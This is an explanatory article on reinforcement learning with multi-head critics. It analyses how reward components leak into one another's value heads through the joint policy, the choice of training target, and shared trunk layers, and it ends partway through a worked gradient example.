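# Leakage between reward components in multi-head value networks with shared layers

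## What is a multi-head value network, and what would count as leakage?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and designers often build it as a sum of terms. A walking robot, for example, might earn points for forward progress and lose points for falling over. Most agents learn to predict only the total, but a *multi-head value network* predicts each term separately. This neural network has one output, or *head*, per term, and all the heads are built on the same layers.

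Separate heads let a designer see what an agent expects from an action, for instance that a shortcut will save time but risk a fall. The designer can also change what the agent pursues by adjusting the weight on each head, which sets how much that head counts in the agent's choices. Both uses depend on the assumption that a head labeled "falling" predicts only falling. To see how that assumption could fail, we need to know exactly what a head predicts and how it learns to predict it.

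### Values, and how an agent learns them

Lunar Lander is a small simulated task in which an agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation that it uses to choose what to do. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a widely used public version, the state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle, its rate of turn, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four *actions*: fire the main engine, fire the left engine, fire the right engine, or do nothing. It loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. It also loses 0.3 points for every frame of main-engine thrust and 0.03 for every frame of side-engine thrust. Along the way, it gains points for approaching the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching down with the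 legs.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the discounting effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

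The central quantity in what follows is the *action value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The value of an action therefore depends on how the agent will act afterwards. For example, the correct $Q$ for firing the main engine in a given state differs between a pilot who will fumble the touchdown and one who won't.

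An agent could learn $Q$ by waiting for an episode to end, adding up the rewards and nudging its prediction toward the sum. Such sums are noisy, since they pile up the randomness of every step on the way. Many methods therefore use *bootstrapping*, in which the agent trains a prediction on the next prediction. After one step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent computes a *target*,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

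and moves its old prediction a small part of the way toward it:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and the update shrinks the gap between $y$ and the old prediction. Suppose a network predicts only the future penalty for main-engine fuel, and its current prediction is −6. The engine fires for one frame, which adds a penalty of −0.3, and the network's prediction for the next step is −5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is −0.3 − 4.95 = −5.25, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from −6 to −5.925. The fuel use for the rest of the descent hasn't been observed yet, so the target is mostly the network's own prediction, and an error in the prediction for $s'$ passes into the prediction for $s$.

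The formula leaves open which next action $a'$ to use. If it is the action the policy takes, the method is called Sarsa, and $Q$ approaches the values of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest predicted value, and $Q$ approaches the values of the best possible policy. The choice matters much more with several heads than with a single prediction, because the best next action for saving fuel may be a terrible one for avoiding a crash.

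In a tiny problem, the agent can keep a table with one entry for every state and action, and each update changes only one entry. Lunar Lander's positions and velocities vary continuously, so the agent needs a neural network instead, and each change to the network's weights shifts the predictions for many states. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that bootstrapped learning of a fixed policy's values converges to the correct values with a table, under suitable conditions, but may diverge with a nonlinear network.

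Many current systems also use two networks. A policy network, the *actor*, selects actions, while a value network, the *critic*, estimates how good those actions are and supplies the error signal used to improve the actor. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this actor-critic design as the basis of many deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The heads belong to the critic, so they don't choose actions directly, but the actor learns to take actions that their combined output rates highly.

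### One trunk, several heads

To build a multi-head critic, the designer first splits the reward into named *reward components* $R_1, \dots, R_m$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, so that the total reward is $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to adapt an existing actor-critic algorithm by giving its value network $m$ outputs instead of one. The algorithm's usual update trains each output on only its own reward component. To improve the policy, the algorithm uses the weighted sum of the outputs as the ordinary value.

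For Lunar Lander, the reward is split into nine components: landing, crash, main engine, side engines, and five terms for the legs, angle, position and velocity. All heads share two layers of 256 units each, called the *trunk*. The network takes eight state numbers and two engine throttles as input, since this version of the task allows continuous control of the engines. With these inputs, the trunk contains 68,608 adjustable weights. Each head adds 257, so the heads share more than 96 percent of the network's weights. The crash head's own part is one weighted sum over the trunk's last layer.

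When the agent chooses from a small set of actions, each head outputs one number per action, four in the standard Lunar Lander. The agent adds up the heads' outputs for each action and takes the action with the largest total. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes such a network as a single agent with multiple heads. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same pattern to train two-legged robots to walk, and *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses it to adjust video compression. The 2024 paper's stated reason for sharing a trunk is that one network can replace many.

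An agent can make separate predictions for each component without a shared trunk, though. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, which also uses Lunar Lander, defines a separate value function for each component and mentions only that the networks may share their initial layers.

There is also no single correct way to split the reward, and the split limits what each head's output can show. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task with the reward already split, has four components, one of which gives −100 for a crash and +100 for a landing. A head for that component could output a value near zero because the agent is about equally likely to crash or land, or because it is likely to hover without doing either. Separate crash and landing heads would distinguish the two cases.

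### Why the heads should add up

Call the expected discounted sum of one component's future rewards its *component value*, $Q_i^{\pi}$, and the weighted sum of the component values the *composite value*. For the recipe to work, the composite value has to equal the ordinary action value of the total reward. It does, and the proof takes three lines. All expectations are for an agent that starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$:

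$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The first line defines $Q$, and the second writes the reward as a sum of components. The third follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent.

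The proof doesn't require a good policy, and van Seijen and colleagues derive the same identity for an agent that acts at random. The components can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state, as long as the total is a weighted sum of them. But $\pi$ has to be the same policy in every term. If the fuel value assumed one style of flying and the crash value another, the third line would no longer follow from the second, and the sum would not be the value of any single policy.

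The identity holds for true values, but a network's outputs are only estimates of them, and errors in the heads can cancel. If the landing head is 5 points too high and the crash head is 5 points too low, then with equal weights the composite value is exactly right, and the agent picks the same actions as it would with perfect heads. So good flying is only weak evidence that the individual heads are accurate.

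### Two routes for leakage

*Leakage* is any influence of one reward component on the output of another component's head. It can happen in two ways, which require different responses.

One way reward components can affect each other's values is through the agent's behaviour. The agent follows a single *joint policy*, chosen to maximise the composite value, so every component influences it. Suppose a lander high above the pad can descend in two ways. A careful descent fires the main engine for 40 frames and crashes 2 percent of the time, while a quick one fires it for 10 frames and crashes 10 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting and the minor reward terms, the component values are as follows.

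| Descent | Landing | Crash | Fuel | Composite, fuel weight 1 | Composite, fuel weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +98 | −2 | −12 | 84 | 60 |
| Quick | +90 | −10 | −3 | 77 | 71 |

With a fuel weight of 1, the agent descends carefully, and an accurate crash head outputs −2. If the designer triples the fuel weight and retrains the agent, it descends quickly instead, and an accurate crash head outputs −10. The crash penalty is still 100 points, and the moon's physics are the same. The crash head's output changed because the higher fuel weight made the agent fly differently.

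This is called *policy dependence*, and it isn't an error. The head is trained to predict crashes under the joint policy, and −10 is the correct prediction under the new joint policy. More accurate training would bring the prediction closer to −10. But the number doesn't measure how much the agent "minds" crashing, apart from its other goals. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that the heads describe expectations only under the policy the agent has learned, and don't show what to expect once the agent has re-optimised for new weights.

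*Trunk interference* is the other route, through the shared weights. In a simple example, only one trunk unit matters for some state. Its output is 1.0, which the crash head multiplies by −2 and the fuel head by −12, and both products are correct. Training on a batch with unusually low fuel use then lowers the unit's output to 0.9, so the crash head outputs −1.8. The correct value is still −2, because the agent flies exactly as before and crashes just as often. Training on one component has therefore introduced an error into another component's prediction.

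If the agent stored each component's values in a separate lookup table, trunk interference would be impossible, because fuel updates could never change a crash entry. Policy dependence would remain in full, because each table would still have to hold values for the joint policy. In a real network, the two routes can also affect each other. Interference that distorts the composite value may change which action looks best, and a changed policy gives every head a new target.

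Two effects are easy to confuse with trunk interference. The first is helpful leakage, where what the trunk learns from fuel data also helps it predict crashes and so moves the crash head toward its target. This still counts as leakage because fuel data has influenced the crash head, and MacGlashan and colleagues mention better shared representations as a possible benefit of many heads. The second is an error that doesn't come from another component. A crash can only subtract points, so a positive output from a crash head is wrong under every policy. MacGlashan and colleagues saw their crash head drift above zero after the agent had learned to land. Juozapaitis and colleagues found similar impossible values in heads for penalties and traced them to Adam, the optimisation algorithm that adjusted the weights, which produced small positive values early in training that bootstrapping then amplified.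 An impossible output therefore proves that something went wrong with the head, but a further test is needed to show that another component caused it.

Whether the trunk carries fuel information is a separate question from whether fuel training distorts the crash head's output, and evidence on one does not settle the other. For any given state, the trunk's units produce a list of numbers, their *activations*, and every head computes its output from that same list. The list has to contain the information the fuel head uses, so a small additional network trained on the activations will probably be able to recover the fuel prediction. This does not by itself make the crash head leaky, because that head applies its own weights to the list, and those weights can cancel out or ignore whatever has no bearing on crashes. Some overlap is also expected in an accurate network, since speed and altitude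 are relevant to both fuel and crashes.

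## Whose future behaviour does each head predict?

A designer who trains several heads by bootstrapping has to choose which next action each head's target assumes. The fuel head, for example, could assume the action that burns the least fuel or the action the agent will actually take, which may burn a lot of fuel to avoid a crash. This choice determines whether policy dependence can arise and whether the sum of the heads still identifies the best action.

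To keep interference from the shared layers out of the comparison, suppose for now that each head stores its values in its own table, and that the agent tries every action in every state often enough for the tables to become exact.

### Three training targets

Every target below adds a component's immediate reward to the discounted prediction of that component's own head. The only difference is the next action.

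The *own-greedy target* assumes the action that is best for component $i$ alone:

$$y_i = R_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

van Seijen and colleagues use it as the basic setting of their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA). With this target, a head learns the return its component would collect if that component alone chose every later action. No other component appears in the formula, so none can move the target. But each head now assumes a different policy, so the sum is generally not the value of any policy the agent could follow.

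The *joint-policy target* assumes the action that is best for the composite value:

$$y_i = R_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j w_j Q_j(s',a')$$

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed a design in which several learners, each with its own reward, send their action values to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. Each learner trains with Sarsa, so its training target uses that learner's value for the action the arbitrator takes next. In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses that action instead.

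Multiplying each joint-policy target by its weight and adding them up shows why this works:

$$\sum_i w_i y_i = R + \gamma \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a^*) = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q$ is the composite value, and the right-hand side is the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward. The composite therefore converges to the optimal value, and the agent learns to choose optimal actions. With Sarsa, the next action is sometimes exploratory, so the heads predict the returns of an agent that still explores, and the result holds only as exploration approaches zero. The drawback is that $a^*$ depends on every component, so any component can change every head's target.

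The *random-policy target* assumes that the agent picks its next action blindly, with equal probability for each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions:

$$y_i = R_i + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

van Seijen and colleagues offer this as an alternative for HRA. Other components can't move the target, because the assumed policy never changes. And since all the heads assume the same policy, they do add up to the true value of the total reward under random behaviour. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum will beat a random agent, but nothing guarantees that it acts optimally.

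### A worked example

An example task has two reward components, A and B, each with weight 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the agent can choose "stop", which gives A = 4 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives no reward and leads to a second state. There the agent can choose "take", which gives A = 10 and B = −*p*, or "leave", which gives A = 2. Either choice ends the episode.

All three targets give the same values in the second state, because no action follows the one taken there. They differ only in their value for "go". The last column of the table gives the discounted total reward the agent collects.

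| Penalty *p* | Target | Head A, "go" | Head B, "go" | Sum | Choice at the start | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Joint-policy | 9 | −3.6 | 5.4 | go | 5.4 |
| 4 | Own-greedy | 9 | 0 | 9 | go | 5.4 |
| 4 | Random-policy | 5.4 | −1.8 | 3.6 | stop | 4 |
| 6 | Joint-policy | 9 | −5.4 | 3.6 | stop | 4 |
| 6 | Own-greedy | 9 | 0 | 9 | go | 3.6 |
| 6 | Random-policy | 5.4 | −2.7 | 2.7 | stop | 4 |
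| 9 | Joint-policy | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | stop | 4 |
| 9 | Own-greedy | 9 | 0 | 9 | go | 1.8 |
| 9 | Random-policy | 5.4 | −4.05 | 1.35 | stop | 4 |

Under the joint policy, raising *p* from 6 to 9 changes head A's value of "go" even though A's reward stays the same. With *p* = 6, "take" is worth 10 − 6 = 4 in the second state and "leave" is worth 2, so the agent would take. The value of "go" is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 for head A and 0.9 × −6 = −5.4 for head B. With *p* = 9, "take" is worth only 1, so the agent would leave. The value of "go" falls by four fifths to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for head A and rises to 0 for head B.

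The agent also stops at the start in both cases, so an observer would notice no difference. Head B's predicted penalty fell to 0 when the penalty got harsher, which looks like the wrong direction, but both heads' predictions are exactly right for the joint policy. Head B's 0 does mean that going carries no risk of a penalty, but only for an agent that would leave.

The own-greedy heads stay at 9 and 0 whatever *p* is. A policy that maximised B alone would always leave, so B's head never includes the penalty, even though the penalty is B's own reward for "take". The sum of 9 combines the 10 points from taking with the zero penalty from leaving, and no single action gives both. With *p* = 9, the agent therefore goes, then leaves because "leave" is worth more than "take" in the second state, and earns 1.8 when it could have earned 4.

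With the random-policy heads, the agent chooses correctly at *p* = 6 and *p* = 9 but not at *p* = 4. Their predictions are based on the agent leaving half the time, so they undervalue "go", and the agent earns 4 when it could have earned 5.4. Head A's prediction does stay at 5.4 for all three values of *p*, and head B's changes only with its own penalty.

### How far a change of policy can move a head

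The drop from 9 to 1.8 is large for such a small task. A standard result, the *performance difference lemma*, shows how large such shifts can get in general. Write $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ for component $i$'s expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The *advantage* of an action for component $i$ is how much better that component does if the agent takes the action once and then returns to $\pi$:

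$$\Delta_i^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) - V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

When the agent switches from $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$, the component's value changes by the sum of the discounted advantages that the agent meets along the way:

$$V_i^{\pi'}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta_i^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The proof uses the fact that the advantage at step $t$ is the expected value of $R_i + \gamma V_i^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V_i^{\pi}(s_t)$. Over an episode, the expected discounted rewards add up to $V_i^{\pi'}(s_0)$. The value terms cancel except for $-V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$, because each step adds the next state's value and the following step subtracts it.

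In the example with *p* = 9, leaving in the second state has an advantage over taking of 2 − 10 = −8 for A and 0 − (−9) = +9 for B. For "go", one step earlier, these differences become −7.2 and +8.1. The −7.2 accounts for head A's entire drop from 9 to 1.8. The harsher penalty alone would lower head B's prediction from −5.4 to −8.1, but the change of policy raises it by 8.1, to 0. So even a change in a component's own reward can affect its head partly through the policy.

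The lemma also limits how much a component's value can change. If both policies are deterministic, the advantage is zero at every step where they choose the same action, so only the steps where they differ contribute. If no such step shifts component $i$ by more than $c$ points, its value can change by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is a loose $100c$, so steps that each lower the component by 0.3 points could lower its value by as much as 30.

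The limit on how the composite can change does not apply to the individual heads. When an agent with fixed rewards switches to an action that is better for the composite, the weighted sum of the advantages is positive, but any one of them can be strongly negative. The contrast is sharpest when two actions are nearly tied. At *p* = 8, "take" and "leave" are both worth 2 in the second state. If *p* rises from 7.99 to 8.01, head A falls from 9 to 1.8 and head B rises from about −7.2 to 0. Anyone monitoring only the composite would miss the switch, because the composite value of "go" barely moves from 1.8.

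### Do joint-policy heads still mean anything?

Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that the values from heads of this kind are meaningful only when the agent combines them. Their method splits the reward into channels, lets each channel store its values on its own scale (a logarithmic one, for example), and trains all channels on the next action that is best for the composite. They conclude that a channel's value doesn't represent the expected return from that channel's rewards.

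This seems too strong. It's true that a joint-policy head doesn't solve the optimality equation for its own component, since the action it assumes is often not the best one for that component. But once the joint policy has settled, an accurate head satisfies

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

which is the equation that defines component $i$'s expected return under $\pi$. The number has a clear meaning. What it lacks is a meaning that someone could state without mentioning the other components.

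The claim holds up better while the policy is still changing, or when it never fully settles. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study agents that predict the joint probability distribution of the components' returns. For a fixed policy, they prove that repeated updates converge to the correct joint distribution, and so to the correct value of each component. For an agent that always picks the best action for the total, their proof covers only the expected total. It can't simply be extended to the components, because actions that tie on the total can have different component values. At *p* = 8, the correct values for the stop/go heads could be 9 and −7.2, or 1.8 and 0, depending on how the agent breaks the tie, and the total is 1.8 either way. If the agent keeps switching between the two actions, the total could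 be stable while the heads' predictions never settle.

Several later methods use joint-policy targets without any trouble in control. *Hybrid and dynamic policy gradient* (HDPG), the method for two-legged robots in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, is an explicit correction of HRA. The paper's complaint is that HRA updates its heads under different policies and so ignores how other components affect the overall value. HDPG instead uses

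$$y_i = R_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action its actor selects. There are six heads, for gait, forward steps, motor torque, pelvis height, orientation and falling, and only the last layer of the critic is separate.

In simulated walking, the total reward started to rise after about 2,000 training episodes with HDPG, 4,000 with a plain multi-head critic and 6,000 with a single-output critic. On the benchmark task Walker2d, the plain multi-head version averaged 3,162 points over ten runs and the single-output version 2,399, though the standard deviation was above 1,100 for both. Splitting the critic seems to have helped, at least on some tasks, but on slopes the two did about equally well. None of these comparisons includes own-greedy heads, so they don't test the effect of changing the target. Every 20 episodes, HDPG also updates how strongly each head influences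 the actor, which can also shift the joint policy and therefore the heads' targets.

Zhang and colleagues compared their joint-policy method with HRA on six Atari games, with three training runs per method. Their method matched or beat HRA on all six. But it also predicts whole distributions, while HRA predicts averages, so its gains can't all be attributed to the joint-policy target. A method that predicts the distribution of the undivided reward did better than theirs on several of the games.

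The heads must all evaluate the same policy, but they can learn in different ways. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) trained eight separate tables on a task where the agent must pick up a key in the first step to reach a treasure 100 steps later, at the end. Four of the components give small random rewards throughout. Every table used the joint policy, but the degree of bootstrapping differed between tables, depending on how predictable each table's part of the state was. This agent missed the treasure in an average of 669 of 5,000 episodes. When all tables shared one setting, the best average was 1,881, and results varied greatly between runs. A designer can therefore protect one component's learning from noise in another while keeping the joint-policy target.

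### Why own-greedy heads overestimate

Russell and Zimdars argued that own-greedy learners lead to suboptimal behaviour even when each one learns its own task perfectly. They showed this with a counterexample, as Fatemi and Tavakoli recount. Each learner's forecasts are based on it controlling all later actions, but the arbitrator controls them, so the arbitrator adds up forecasts that can't all come true. Sarsa avoids the problem because each learner trains on what the arbitrator actually does next.

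Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what goes wrong. They call the separate learners advisors, and the own-greedy, random-policy and joint-policy targets "egocentric", "agnostic" and "empathic" planning. Their analysis of the egocentric case starts from an inequality that holds for any non-negative weights:

$$\sum_j w_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j w_j Q_j(s',a')$$

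The left-hand side uses each advisor's own best action, while the right-hand side uses one action for all advisors. A correct composite value requires the right-hand side, but own-greedy heads sum to the left-hand side. The two sides are equal if one action is best for every advisor, and the gap grows as the advisors disagree. In the second state of the stop/go example with *p* = 9, the left-hand side is 10 + 0 = 10 and the right-hand side is 2.

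The error is therefore always an overestimate, and it is largest in states where the components conflict. An agent that seeks high values will be drawn to those states. Laroche and colleagues call the extreme case an *attractor*. Suppose an agent can reach goal 1 for a reward of $r_1$, reach goal 2 for $r_2$, or stay put. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Advisor 1's value for staying is $\gamma r_1$, as if the agent would collect $r_1$ one step later, and advisor 2's is $\gamma r_2$ for the same reason. The values for staying sum to $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, compared with $r_1$ or $r_2$ for going to a goal. If the two rewards are equal and the discount factor is above 0.5, staying has the higher value at every step, so the agent never moves.

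In general, a state is an attractor if

$$\max_{a} \sum_j w_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a)$$

The left side is the highest sum that any action offers, and the right side is the sum the agent would assign to wasting one step and staying in the same state. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water. A random choice would save the donkey because its options are tied, but adding randomness doesn't help the agent, which rates standing still strictly above everything else. Forbidding it to stand still doesn't help either if it can wander among several such states without ever finishing a goal.

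They also give an example from navigation. An agent stands with a wall to the south and three fruits placed so that a step in any other direction brings it next to one fruit and further from the other two. Such a step is worth $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$ in total, while bumping into the wall is worth $3\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are about 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

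Two conditions rule out attractors, but both are restrictive. The first is that, for every advisor, no action is ever worse than doing nothing for a turn. That can hold in scheduling, where each advisor is responsible for the progress of one job, but it fails in navigation, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Even where it holds, the agent may still act suboptimally. The second is heavy discounting. For deterministic tasks with no negative rewards, where the agent can undo every move, Laroche and colleagues prove that no state is an attractor if $\gamma \le 1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. With four directions to move in, the discount factor can be at most 1/3, so a reward five steps away counts for 0.4 percent of its undiscounted value and the agent can hardly plan.

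### How the targets compare in experiments

van Seijen and colleagues tested two of the targets on a fruit-collection task. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which hold a fruit in any one episode. Each fruit is worth 1 point, and an episode ends when the agent has eaten all five or after 300 steps. They split the reward into ten components, one per location. The network takes 110 binary inputs for the agent's position and the fruits present, passes them through one shared layer of 250 hidden units, and feeds ten heads with four outputs each, one per direction. A last layer with fixed weights adds up the heads.

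For comparison, the researchers trained the same network as an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which applies its training error to the final sums, whereas HRA applies a separate error to each head. The DQN's training doesn't determine how the total divides among the ten heads, so their individual outputs have no reliable meaning. A random policy generated all the training data. After every episode, the researchers measured how well the agent did when it picked the action with the highest sum. They tuned the learning rate and discount factor separately for each method.

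HRA learned clearly better than the DQN. HRA adds its heads' values together, and it did best with random-policy targets, which assume the agent will act randomly. Own-greedy targets, which train each head to predict the optimal value for its own reward component, did worse. The order was reversed for the DQN, which learns a single value and did best with the usual optimal-value target.

Conflicts between fruits of the kind Laroche and colleagues describe are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate a cause, and the tuned discount factor may have removed the worst attractors. Random-policy values work here because a random walker is more likely to stumble on a nearby fruit than on a distant one, so the sum is still higher in places with fruit close by. van Seijen and colleagues report that this target leads to good, though not optimal, behaviour in many navigation tasks. They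 did not try joint-policy heads, so the experiment can't show whether those would have done better.

This set-up happens to remove policy dependence entirely for the winning agent, because neither its targets nor its training data depend on the other heads' value estimates. An own-greedy or random-policy target does not fully isolate a head if the joint policy determines which states the agent visits, since the other heads then still influence its training data. A stop/go agent that nearly always stops will rarely visit the second state, and a head can be badly wrong about states that are missing from its data.

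Isolated targets also let each head work with less input. Van Seijen and colleagues improved HRA by giving each head only the agent's position and the flag for its own fruit, while the same restricted network made the DQN worse. They then gave the heads knowledge of which states end a component's rewards, which simplified the input so much that they could drop the hidden layer and turn every head into an exact table. Performance jumped again. This hints that the shared layer had been limiting the heads' performance, but the extra knowledge could also explain the gain.

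HRA's best-known result, on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, also comes from random-policy values stored in tables, with no trunk. For each location in the maze, the agent learned how soon a random walk would get there. The value of a pellet, fruit or ghost was then the value of its location multiplied by its points, with −1,000 for a ghost. HRA scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. Early versions reached about 10,000 points and then got worse as they learned more, because the ghost values outweighed everything else when only a few pellets were left. The fix was to rescale the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and cut the ghost multiplier to −10.

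Laroche and colleagues identify this kind of timidity as the typical weakness of random-policy heads. A head that assumes random movement near a ghost predicts a collision, even though the real agent would turn away. They tested all three targets on Pac-Boy, a maze game with 76 positions and two ghosts that move at random. Each of 75 positions has a 50 percent chance of containing a fruit. A fruit adds 1 point, and contact with a ghost subtracts 10. The random-policy agent did poorly at collecting fruit near the ghosts. The own-greedy agent got stuck in attractors when the discount factor was high. When the discount factor was low, it scored well but became very unstable when the researchers added noise. The joint-policy agent scored well and was robust to the noise.

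### Can an isolated target ever choose correctly?

Own-greedy and random-policy targets both keep other reward components out of each head, but both lead to wrong choices. A variation on the stop/go task shows that no target can keep each head isolated and still lead to the right decision when the heads are summed.

Keep the discount factor of 0.9 and the 4 points that A pays for "stop". In the second state, let A pay 3 points either for "take" or for "leave", and let B do the same. That makes four possible tasks:

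| | B pays 3 for "take" | B pays 3 for "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays 3 for "take"** | "go" is worth 5.4: go | "go" is worth 2.7: stop |
| **A pays 3 for "leave"** | "go" is worth 2.7: stop | "go" is worth 5.4: go |

The agent should go only when the components agree, because one action in the second state then collects both rewards. Otherwise it can collect only one, and stopping is better.

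Let $x$ be head A's output for "go" minus its output for "stop", and let $y$ be the same difference for head B. If the heads are isolated, $x$ can depend on what A pays for but not on what B pays for, so it has just two possible values, $x_{\text{take}}$ and $x_{\text{leave}}$. The same goes for $y$. The agent goes when $x + y$ is positive and stops when it is negative, so correct choices in all four tasks require

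$$x_{\text{take}} + y_{\text{take}} > 0, \qquad x_{\text{leave}} + y_{\text{leave}} > 0$$

$$x_{\text{take}} + y_{\text{leave}} < 0, \qquad x_{\text{leave}} + y_{\text{take}} < 0$$

Adding the two conditions in the top line makes the sum of all four numbers positive, while adding the two in the bottom line makes the same sum negative. Both can't be true, so the agent makes a mistake in at least one task, whatever the heads learn. The argument requires only that each head's output depends on its own component and that the agent adds the outputs.

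A designer who wants optimal actions from a sum of heads therefore has to accept that each head's value depends on the policy. The own-greedy value is still useful because it is the most that its component could collect under any policy. In the stop/go task with *p* = 9, A's own-greedy value is 9 and its joint-policy value is 1.8, so "go" could bring A far more than it is expected to collect under the joint policy. An agent could learn both values and use only the joint-policy ones to choose its actions.

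Joint-policy heads are also harder to separate within a network. An own-greedy head for one fruit needs only the positions of the agent and that fruit. A joint-policy head for the same fruit has to predict where the agent will go next, which depends on all the other fruits and the ghosts. Laroche and colleagues' proof that joint-policy heads reach the optimal solution therefore requires every head to receive the full state, although in Pac-Boy the heads worked well with less. Heads that all need the same input are natural candidates for a shared trunk.

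## How can training on one component change another component's head?

When heads share a trunk, training on one reward component can change the values another component's head predicts, which separate tables would prevent. To isolate this effect, we assume for now that the policy is fixed, so each head has one correct value to learn.

### One gradient step

Write $\theta$ for the trunk's weights and $Q_i(x)$ for head $i$'s output for a state and action $x$. The head's error is its output minus its target, $\delta_i = Q_i(x) - y_i$. Training reduces half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^2$, by moving each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of $\eta$ and the target treated as a constant, the trunk's new weights are

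$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \delta_i\, \nabla_\theta Q_i(x)$$

The *gradient* $\nabla_\theta Q_i(x)$ lists how much head $i$'s output changes per unit of change in each trunk weight. Head $j$ has such a list too. Multiplying each weight's movement by head $j$'s entry for that weight and adding up the products gives the approximate change in head $j$'s output, for the same input or any other input $\bar{x}$:

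$$\Delta Q_j(\bar{x}) \approx -\eta\, \delta_i\, \nabla_\theta Q_j(\bar{x}) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q_i(x)$$

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives this relation for two state-action pairs of a single value function. The same derivation works with a second head in place of the second pair. Head $i$'s private weights drop out of the relation because head $j$ doesn't use them.

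The last factor, the inner product of the two gradients, measures how much the heads rely on the same trunk weights. For a trunk with a single linear layer, it equals $(u_i \cdot u_j)(x \cdot \bar{x})$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the heads' private weights and $x$ and $\bar{x}$ are the two inputs. Training head $i$ therefore moves head $j$ most when both put large weights on the same units and the inputs are similar. The formula does not include head $j$'s error, so training head $i$ can make head $j$ inaccurate even if it was perfectly accurate before.

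### A trunk with one unit

Suppose the input is 1, the trunk has a single weight of 1, and heads A and B each multiply the trunk's output by 1. Both heads then output 1. A's target is 1 and B's is 5, so A has no error and B's error is −4. One gradient step of size 0.1 on B's error raises the trunk weight by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, to 1.4, so head A now outputs 1.4 instead of 1.

If both heads keep training, and their private weights train along with the trunk, the outputs develop as follows.

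| Steps | Head A (target 1) | Head B (target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 3.26 |
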